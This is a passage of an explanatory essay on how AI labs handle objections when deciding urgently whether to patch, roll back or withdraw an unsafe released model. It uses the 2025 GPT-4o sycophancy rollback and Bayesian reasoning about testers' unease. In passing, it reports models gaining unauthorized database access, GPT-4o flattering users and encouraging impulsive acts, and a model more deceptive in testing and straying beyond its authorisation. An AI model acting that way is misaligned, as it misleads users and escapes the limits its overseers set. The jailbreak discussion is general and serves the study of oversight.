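# Structured dissent in AI labs' urgent deployment and rollback decisions

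## The decision a lab faces when a released model proves unsafe

Structured dissent means arrangements, set up in advance, for people to send objections to whoever is making a decision and get an answer. An AI lab is a company that develops large AI models and offers them to the public. A lab tests a model before release, but it may learn days or months later that the model can help with something dangerous that nobody had spotted, or that a protection around it no longer works. A person or body, called the decider here, then has to decide, sometimes within hours, whether the model stays available. The decider should hear objections both from people who think the lab is responding too slowly to a real danger and from people who think it is about to cut off its users over a scare.

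The problem of a released model proving unsafe used to be mostly hypothetical. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer and colleagues (2026) note that over the past year models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent. *Deployment corrections* (2023) had already argued that managing catastrophic risk has to include contingency plans for when pre-release checks fall short.

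### How a model fails, and how the lab finds out

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from causing harm. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous material.

Anthropic (2026), the lab behind the Claude models, has a plan from October 2024 on its website that describes four layers of safeguards. The first is access controls, which are looser for vetted partners who need them to be. Classifiers then score each answer while the model is still producing it. Slower monitoring checks the output again; a model that uses little compute might scan it first and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. Finally, a rapid-response procedure deals with whatever gets past the other layers.

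The problem is usually a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow, such as a formatting trick that works on one question and fails on the next. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, such as answering any question about growing a pathogen. It is far more serious because someone who couldn't devise a jailbreak can copy it from a forum and keep asking questions.

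A lab can learn from many sources that a released model is unsafe. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, automated monitoring, an employee's report or user feedback can trigger OpenAI's incident plan. Outside researchers often report through a bug bounty, which pays people for the jailbreaks they find. Labs also attack their own systems, which they call red-teaming. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that in October 2026 it met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants together. It compared the two on its biological-weapons classifiers, using bounties that ran from April to September. If this result holds up, labs will find more failures themselves, and they will be able to check them quickly while nobody outside knows about them yet.

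Reports that a released model is unsafe may come from researchers, users, a rival company that notices the model attacking its systems, or a government with its own intelligence. The lab can verify some of these reports much more easily than others. If a researcher sends the exact prompts, engineers can try to reproduce the behavior the same afternoon. A user's screenshot may be a forgery or a joke, or it may be the only visible sign of a serious problem. An intelligence agency may decline to explain how it knows about the problem.

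### From watching to withdrawal

A lab can take several steps short of switching the model off, and it can combine them. The times below are rough estimates based on the engineering involved.

| Response | What the lab does | Time to take effect | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Leaves the model up, adds monitoring, gathers evidence | At once | Nothing, unless the danger is real |
| Patch | Rewrites the system prompt or retrains a classifier | Minutes to hours for a prompt, hours to days for a classifier | Harmless requests that the new filter blocks by mistake |
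| Restrict | Switches off a function, or limits the model to vetted users | Minutes to hours | The function, or all access for people outside the circle |
| Roll back | Puts an earlier version in place of the current one | Hours to a day or so | Whatever the newer version did better |
| Withdraw | Removes the model without an equivalent replacement | Minutes to hours | The model, and any work that depends on it |

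Monitoring a model uses computing power even when users don't notice it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 at about 20 percent.

A lab can patch a released model quickly by changing its system prompt, or more slowly by retraining a classifier. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a lab places ahead of every conversation, and engineers can change it almost immediately. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic treated this as a stopgap for cases where no proper patch was ready. It is a weak stopgap, since a jailbreak that beats a model's training may well beat an extra paragraph of instructions too. Retraining a classifier is more effective, but the team has to test the new version against ordinary traffic as well as against the attack. Without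 that testing, the classifier may block legitimate requests, such as chemistry students' questions.

A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the flaw, so it is no use against a jailbreak that works on both versions. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model flatter users, and the rollback took about a day. Withdrawing a model, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, stops further use of it through the lab's own service, whatever the flaw is. It also cuts off all of those users at once, including companies that have built products on the model and security teams that use it to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

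All of this applies only when the model runs on computers the lab controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, for anyone to download. The developer can later take the file off its own site but can't remove copies from other people's machines, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to attach a classifier or train the refusals away. The decision to release these models is therefore close to final, and afterwards the developer can mostly just warn people and offer a safer version. A lab whose weights are stolen is in the same position.

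### Who decides

A safety framework is a lab's published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding on development and release. These frameworks are the best public guide to who makes the decision, though each lab writes its own. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical survey by The AI Downside, fairly objects that each lab also runs its own evaluations, grades its own compliance and can revise the text at will.

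Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on risk assessments and any deployment plans that follow from them. The procedure centres on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft each report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise it before the two officers decide. The officers send their decision, together with the internal criticism, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

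The two officers cannot decide alone if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, meaning that its own models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This check is sensible because any company under pressure can easily argue that its rivals offer the same thing. It is less clear whether the check would work in an emergency, since it applies to a report that takes weeks to prepare, and the policy has no separate procedure for withdrawing a released model quickly. Presumably the same two officers would decide, with whatever information they had by then.

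The current policy also leaves the officers to decide whether to withdraw a model. Under the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with narrower promises, several of which depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

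OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets up a Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The group is therefore guaranteed a hearing but has no veto. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's options range from approving a deployment to requesting more evaluation or stronger protections. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the group's leadership rotated on one-year terms to mix experience with fresh views.

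Constantin reported on August 18, 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so it is uncertain how much of the current version will survive. A companion article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), covered a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to a new model. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators with a section on critical incidents that covers steps from detection and triage to external reporting. OpenAI describes the existing framework as the foundation of this newer one.

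Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 2024. Under its February 2025 version, plans for responding to a dangerous capability went to internal councils, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, for approval. That version did not specify which council would decide a given case, which is tolerable for a planned release but awkward when the decision is urgent.

### What the law requires, and by when

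The main American law in force is the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the state's Office of Emergency Services, Cal OES (2025). The text, which the legal site Counsel Stack reprints, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The first report can be short and the developer may amend it later, so a developer can't withhold a report because its knowledge is incomplete. Members of the public can also file reports, so Cal OES may hear of a failure before the lab does.

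New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline, but it is not yet in force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date and says the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law. The official text, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), sets a limit of 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the reasonable-belief clause, a lab could delay the deadline by postponing the meeting where it would make that determination.

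In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text from July 2025, sets deadlines for developers that sign it to show compliance. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

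Many alarming discoveries will not trigger any of these deadlines. Another law firm, ZwillGen, summarises California's critical incidents in *Artificial Intelligence* as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. The definition published by the New York State Senate begins with tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury. A researcher's email containing a working jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone may well not meet these definitions, even though such an email is what starts the argument inside a lab about whether to act.

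California's SB 53 also lets a lab report a problem on time and leave the model running. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to build in a means of shutting a model down. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists the absence of this "kill switch" requirement among the differences in SB 53. SB 53 does put some indirect pressure on labs. ZwillGen notes that it forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks, so a lab that breaks a published promise to withdraw a model under certain conditions cannot legally claim to have kept it. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though such a request is unlikely to arrive within the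 first few hours.

### Two ways to be wrong

The lab therefore makes the decision in those first hours, and it can err either by leaving a dangerous model available or by withdrawing a safe one.

People who disagree about whether to pull a model are disagreeing about three quantities: the probability *p* that the flaw is as bad as reported, the expected harm *D* if it is and the model stays up, and the harm *W* to users from taking the model away. Leaving the model up causes an expected harm of *p* × *D*, while pulling it causes *W* whether or not the report is right. Pulling it is therefore better when *p* is greater than *W*/*D*. If *D* is a thousand times *W*, that threshold is one in a thousand, and a person who thinks the report is probably wrong should still vote to pull the model.

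Nobody knows any of the three numbers. Someone who opposes withdrawal may doubt *p* because the jailbreak worked once in a demonstration and nobody has repeated it. They may doubt *D* because the model's answers contain nothing that a library doesn't; the law from the New York State Senate similarly excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. Or they may think the estimate of *W* is too low because the decider doesn't know how many hospitals and security teams rely on the model. People who favor withdrawal can dispute the same estimates in the opposite direction. The comparison also leaves out the intermediate options in the table above. Switching off one function may remove most of *D* while incurring only a small part of *W*, so sometimes the most useful objection is that the group has considered only two of its five options.

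Objections like these are easy to miss when a decision is rushed. If the decision is due by evening, it goes to whoever is awake and reachable, and that person hears a summary in which someone has already played down the doubts. The person who knows the inconvenient fact about hospitals may be on a sales team that nobody thought to call.

The evidence is also incomplete when it matters most, and it can change quickly. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it did. Astra was still awaiting release, and OpenAI had time to run the tests. With a released model, a person who objects in the first hour usually can't prove the point, and in most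 meetings the burden of proof falls on whoever opposes the plan.

Commercial pressure also discourages a lab from withdrawing a model. The lab can see the lost revenue the same day, but it can't see the attack that the withdrawal prevented, and rivals are ready to take its customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that commercial competition "driving a race to the bottom is very real," but he also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that his company has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Although this is his account of his own company, it is a reason not to assume that commercial pressure always determines the decision.

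Pressure can also favor a rollback. Once newspapers report a failure or a government contacts the lab about it, pulling the model becomes the comfortable choice. An engineer who believes a classifier patch would fix the problem then has to argue for keeping a supposedly dangerous product on the market, knowing they will be blamed if the patch fails.

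## What counts as dissent, and how much weight it deserves

That engineer is dissenting, and so is a colleague who wants to pull a model that everyone else in the meeting wants to keep. Dissent here means an objection to the course a group favours, made to the decider, or to someone who will pass it on, while the decision can still change. A dissenter doesn't need proof and may not be able to explain what is wrong, but they do have to make clear that they think the plan is a mistake.

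### Dissent and its neighbours

Someone who asks "Has anyone tried this on long conversations?" hasn't said what they think of the plan. People often use questions to object politely, and the decider then answers only the literal question and moves on. Whoever chairs the meeting can check for an objection by asking the person whether they would release the model today.

Dissent, unlike a veto, leaves the decider free to go ahead with the plan. It also differs from refusing to take part. If an engineer won't run a deployment, a colleague can run it instead, and the decider may never learn why the engineer refused. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation and complaining to it. He worried that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, which deprives the organisation of its best critics.

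Whistleblowers take their concern outside the group that makes the decision, for example to a regulator or a journalist, usually because they have given up on raising it internally. California's SB 53 covers some cases between dissent within that group and whistleblowing. It protects employees who work on severe risks from retaliation when they report a danger, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the person who used it. The channel is useful for a problem that builds slowly, but monthly updates are too infrequent to help with a decision due the same day.

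Structured dissent guarantees only that the decider will hear an objection, not that they will obey it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in roughly this position. A decider has heard an objection if it reached them in a form the objector would recognise and they answered its substance, even if they didn't change the plan. Structured dissent could hardly guarantee more, because when one engineer wants a model deployed and another wants it taken down, the decider has to overrule one of them.

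Deciders may listen to an objection only out of politeness. If they go ahead anyway, they should explain why rather than just acknowledge the objection, and preferably say what evidence would have changed their mind. A dissent record, which is a dated note of the objection and the reply, lets other people check afterwards that they did this.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a lab hearing an objection and overriding it is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's first, short statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them. It also validated people's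 doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI put each candidate update through several kinds of review. Engineers ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts covering things like maths, coding and personality. Internal experts spent time talking to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, though more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. Finally, it ran a small A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's.

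The April update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. One was a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the training pushed the model towards agreeing.

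OpenAI's offline evaluations of an update looked good and A/B testers liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to hold back the update, despite the good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific those flags were. OpenAI writes that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports more specific concerns. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the version known internally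 as HH prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. The testers may have written something vague on the official form and something sharper in the Slack channel, or the people who named the problem may not have been the ones whose comments reached the decider. Either way, the precise objection was far more useful, because a decider who hears that a model flatters people can ask an engineer to give it fifty terrible business plans and count how many it praises. A decider who hears only that the model "feels off" can only launch or wait. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, while OpenAI was still working on its own.

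OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and the model said the idea had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it clearly saw the problem. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

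OpenAI handled the emergency fairly well, putting a partial fix in place within hours of deciding it had a problem. But the rollback may also have needed a dissenter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had himself complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding, so it kept those gains along with some of the flattery.

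Flattery can do serious harm. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases can't be attributed to the few days that HH was available, but they are relevant to *D*, the expected harm from leaving a faulty model up. OpenAI seems to have underestimated *D* when it treated the testers' complaint as a matter of style.

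### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In its May account, OpenAI promised that testers' impressions or other rough evidence could stop a launch, even if A/B tests went well. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch.

OpenAI has made visible progress on measurement. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an update to GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default, cut answers falling short of the company's standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI also had a formal block on some behaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. Both are good news, but they depend on quantifying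 a qualitative worry, and the harder promise concerned worries that nobody has yet managed to quantify.

Two later launches come close to testing that promise. OpenAI released the earlier one, GPT-5.2, in December 2025, shortly after Altman sent staff a "code red" memo about competition from Google. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, and OpenAI released it anyway. An OpenAI executive quoted by Fortune (2025) denied that the memo had set the date and said the model had been in development for many months. Selected customers had also been testing it for several weeks. It is unfair to count this as a breach without knowing what the employees objected to, because they may only have wanted a better product, in which case the promise didn't apply.

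On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns its researchers had voiced. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement carried by Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) that the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. In early 2025, OpenAI had tracked these kinds of behaviour without blocking launches over them.

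However, internal tests had found the same faults. Geo News cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor. The promise covered cases where the numbers look good but the testers are uneasy, and here the numbers looked bad too. OpenAI was also under unusual outside pressure. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

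So there is no public case of OpenAI blocking a launch on unease alone, and no clear case of it breaking the promise. That isn't very surprising, because a company has little reason to announce that it held back a minor update because three people disliked it, and the promise doesn't specify how much unease is enough. More evidence may come from the 42 states that subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" linked to a memo whose goals included 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return visits were among the measures on which HH had done so well.

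### How far three uneasy testers should move a decider

The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account). This is easy to agree with in hindsight, but whoever made the decision needed to know how much weight to give a few people's unease against many good results. Probability theory can help with this.

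Bayes' rule is a way to revise a belief given new evidence. It is simplest with odds. The new odds that the update has a serious fault are the odds before the evidence, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is with a fault than without one.

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | fault) / P(evidence | no fault)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose 5 percent of updates have a behaviour fault serious enough to need a rollback, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 19, and a tester feels uneasy about 60 percent of the faulty updates and 20 percent of the sound ones. Unease is three times as likely when an update is faulty, so one uneasy tester triples the odds of a fault. A content tester halves them, since a tester is content with 40 percent of faulty updates and 80 percent of sound ones.

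| What the decider learns | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 5% |
| The only tester is uneasy | 3 | 14% |
| Three testers work separately and all are uneasy | 27 | 59% |
| Three testers are uneasy, but two are echoing the first | 3 | 14% |
| Ten testers work separately; three are uneasy, seven content | 0.21 | 1% |
| Three separate uneasy testers, and a good score on a test that can't detect the fault | 27 | 59% |
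| Three separate uneasy testers, and a good score on a test that usually detects it | 6 | 24% |

Whether 14 percent or 59 percent is enough to delay a launch depends on how much harm a bad launch and a delay would each do, as with the threshold *W*/*D* for withdrawing a model. If a bad launch does ten times as much harm as a week's delay, and a week is enough to find the fault, waiting is worthwhile above 10 percent, so a single uneasy tester would justify it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already depend on does far more harm than postponing an update, so the same unease might not justify a withdrawal. The same calculation applies to dissent in the other direction, such as when three engineers think a reported jailbreak is a false alarm.

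The difference between 59 percent and 14 percent comes entirely from whether the testers formed their views separately. If one tester tells two colleagues that the model is weird, and they then find it weird too, the decider hears three objections but has little more than one person's evidence. Real cases will usually lie in between, because the colleagues did try the model and could have disagreed. Even testers who never speak to each other aren't fully independent if they all have the same background. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who have internalised the same written specification for the model's behaviour, so they may well share blind spots.

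It makes sense for each tester to write down a verdict before the group talks, so that the decider gets independent votes. The discussion is still useful to the decider because it may turn a vague verdict like "off" into a claim that somebody can test, like "it flatters people".

The decider also needs to know how many people tested the model. Three objections from three testers are alarming. On these numbers, though, a sound update would draw about three objections from ten testers, so that result lowers the chance of a fault. OpenAI's account refers to "some expert testers" but does not give the total or the number who had no complaint, so nobody outside can work out how strong the warning was.

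The last two rows of the table deal with the metrics. A good result is evidence against a fault only if the fault would probably have made the result worse. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so a flattering model could score just as well as a sound one, and the good scores should have barely reduced the decider's concern about the testers' complaint. In the last row, the update passes a test that 90 percent of sound updates pass but only 20 percent of faulty ones do, and this lowers the estimated chance of a fault from 59 to 24 percent, which a hundred more good results on coding and maths wouldn't do.

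The A/B test may have been misleading, because users like flattery. If a flattering update wins such a test 90 percent of the time and a sound one 60 percent, a win raises the probability that the update is flattering from 59 to 68 percent. A/B tests are also poor at detecting harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test on 10,000 typical users, that would be about seven people, and even if the new version were terrible for all seven, the average rating would barely change.

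The metrics were still useful. The A/B test was decent evidence that people would enjoy the update and that it wasn't broken in some ordinary way. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about model training, thinks the mistake came naturally to people in his field. Researchers learn to improve measurable scores, and with hundreds of scores it is easy to assume they cover everything.

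### Why people keep quiet

The calculation for ten testers assumed that the seven who raised no objection were content, but some may have been uneasy and kept quiet. Suppose half of all uneasy testers do that. An objection still triples the odds of a fault, but silence is now much weaker evidence that the update is sound, because 70 percent of testers stay silent when it is faulty and 90 percent when it is sound. Three objections and seven silences then put the chance of a fault at about 20 percent instead of 1 percent. A decider who knows that staff tend to keep quiet should therefore give more weight to the few who object.

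Keeping quiet is common. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared that others would see them as troublemakers or that speaking up would damage a relationship. The sample was small, and people may remember the times they held back better than the times they spoke up, but the finding makes a silence rate of one half seem more plausible.

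In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-run units to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership had higher recorded error rates. A research assistant who didn't know the figures then observed the units and ranked them by how open they were, and his ranking closely matched the error rates. Edmondson concluded that nurses in the open units were probably reporting errors that nurses elsewhere concealed. Eight units is a very small sample, but the same could happen at an AI lab, where a team that reports no concerns about its models may have members who keep their concerns to themselves.

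Her better-known study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), named the idea psychological safety, a belief shared within a team that its members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing with the boss. Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer and had outsiders rate them. Teams that felt safer did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, which was associated with better performance. The study is correlational, so success may have made some teams feel safe. It also measured ordinary work and not a six-hour emergency, although people presumably bring their habits into one.

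People can also withhold what they know without being afraid of anyone. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. The full set of facts favoured candidate A. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all of A's weak points but only some of the strong ones, and different members read different strong points. Those groups could still assemble the complete case for A by telling each other what they had read.

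Most groups failed to choose A, the stronger candidate, when the facts were divided among their members. When everyone had all the facts, 67 percent of individuals preferred A before the discussion and 83 percent of groups chose A after it. In one version with the facts divided up, 25 percent of individuals preferred A before the discussion and 24 percent of groups chose A after it. Support for the weaker candidate, B, rose from 61 to 71 percent, so the discussion made the error slightly worse. The students mostly talked about facts they all already knew. One reason is that a fact four people know has four chances of coming up. Another is that people tend to bring up facts that support the view they arrived with.

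The finding has held up well. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with all of it. A lab responding to an incident is in much the same situation. One person has read the strange conversations and another knows which customers rely on the model, but they talk about the dashboard because everyone has seen it. One fairly easy remedy is to announce who knows what. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion* (1995), Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum had groups solve a murder mystery. Members brought up more of their private clues when everyone knew who had extra information about which suspect.

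Groupthink, the most famous explanation of silence in groups, has weaker support. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups under stress come to value agreement above accuracy, so members censor themselves and mistake the silence for unanimity. He built the theory from American foreign-policy disasters such as the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had opposed the invasion in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for his silence.

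Janis chose famous failures and then looked for their common features, which is a poor way to find causes because successful groups may share those features. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued more broadly in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that researchers had accepted his groupthink theory on thin evidence. For *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992), Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters score historical accounts of government decisions, and found that faulty procedures predicted groupthink but cohesion and external threats did not. An earlier experiment by Matie Flowers, *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), is consistent with this. Groups proposed more solutions when the leader encouraged discussion than when the leader pushed a preferred option, whether or not the members were close.

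This is mostly encouraging for labs, because having the decider speak last is much easier than breaking up good teams, which would be the remedy if friendship caused the trouble. Labs can also appoint someone to argue against the plan, but that has drawbacks.

### Does hindsight flatter the dissenters?

The GPT-4o testers look wise because the update failed. If it had gone well, nobody would have published an account of their doubts, which would have looked like fussiness about tone. Lambert notes that strange models are common in AI development, and that it can be so hard to tell what is off about one that testers can talk themselves into thinking it is either good or bad. One could object that if most launches have a few doubters and most launches go well, then a doubter is usually wrong and a decision-maker should usually ignore them.

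The suspicion about hindsight is well founded. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. He asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts available beforehand. Those who had read a particular ending judged it more likely than the others did. Anyone who reads the GPT-4o story today also knows how it ended.

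But a dissenter can be wrong most of the time and still be worth listening to, depending on the costs. In 100 launches with one tester each, at the same invented rates as before, five launches are faulty and the tester objects to three of them. The tester also objects to 19 of the 95 sound launches, and so is wrong in 19 of 22 objections. Yet a launch with an objection has a 14 percent chance of a serious fault, compared with about 3 percent for a launch without one. If a delay costs one unit and a bad launch costs ten, delaying all 22 launches costs 22 units and saves 30. If a bad launch costs only five units, the delays save 15 and aren't worth it.

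A lab could settle how much weight dissent deserves by counting how many of its launches failed and how many went well, both with and without a prior objection. The GPT-4o case is only one example of a launch that drew an objection and failed. OpenAI counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and it would help a great deal to know whether testers were uneasy about the others too. The March version, GG, is especially interesting because Altman later publicly acknowledged a fault in it. The testers' judgement deserves more weight if they objected to GG as well, and less if they passed it without comment.

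Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that "when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." That may be true, but only a count of how often each was right could show it, because people remember the anecdotes that turned out to be right.

The numbers are hard to collect. Testers would have to write down their verdicts before each launch, and the lab would have to define failure in advance. Otherwise, every launch that somebody had doubted would later seem to have been flawed. A launch that the lab blocks has no outcome, although engineers can keep testing the blocked version to see whether the fault was real. Serious failures are also rare, so any estimate of how often testers catch them would be imprecise. If testers had objected to three out of five failed launches, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true detection rate would run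 from about 15 to 95 percent. A lab would learn faster by also counting smaller faults, such as a patch that engineers had to reverse within a week.

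## Assigning someone to argue the other side

If everyone in an emergency meeting favours the same option, or appears to, the lab can give one person the job of arguing against it. This person is usually called a devil's advocate, after the lawyer the Catholic Church used to appoint to argue against making someone a saint. Because a devil's advocate argues against the favoured option whatever they believe, the group is guaranteed to hear an objection, but everyone also has a reason to dismiss it.

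### The role and its relatives

Suppose a lab is about to withdraw a model because of a reported jailbreak. A devil's advocate would look for weaknesses in that plan, perhaps by asking whether anyone has reproduced the jailbreak or which customers would lose access. They don't have to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second team has to use different assumptions to write a complete rival plan, such as switching off one function and leaving everything else up. The group then debates the two plans. The management researcher Cosier considers this duty to specify an alternative the fundamental difference between the methods.

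A red team attacks the system rather than the decision. It would try the jailbreak, which it could do without an opinion on whether to withdraw the model. An authentic dissenter really thinks withdrawing the model is a mistake.

A decider can infer much less from an assigned objection than from an authentic one. In the earlier example, one tester's unease tripled the estimated odds of a fault. But a devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the objection alone doesn't change the odds. The advocate can still change the decider's mind by pointing to something specific, like a test that nobody ran.

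### Does an assigned critic help?

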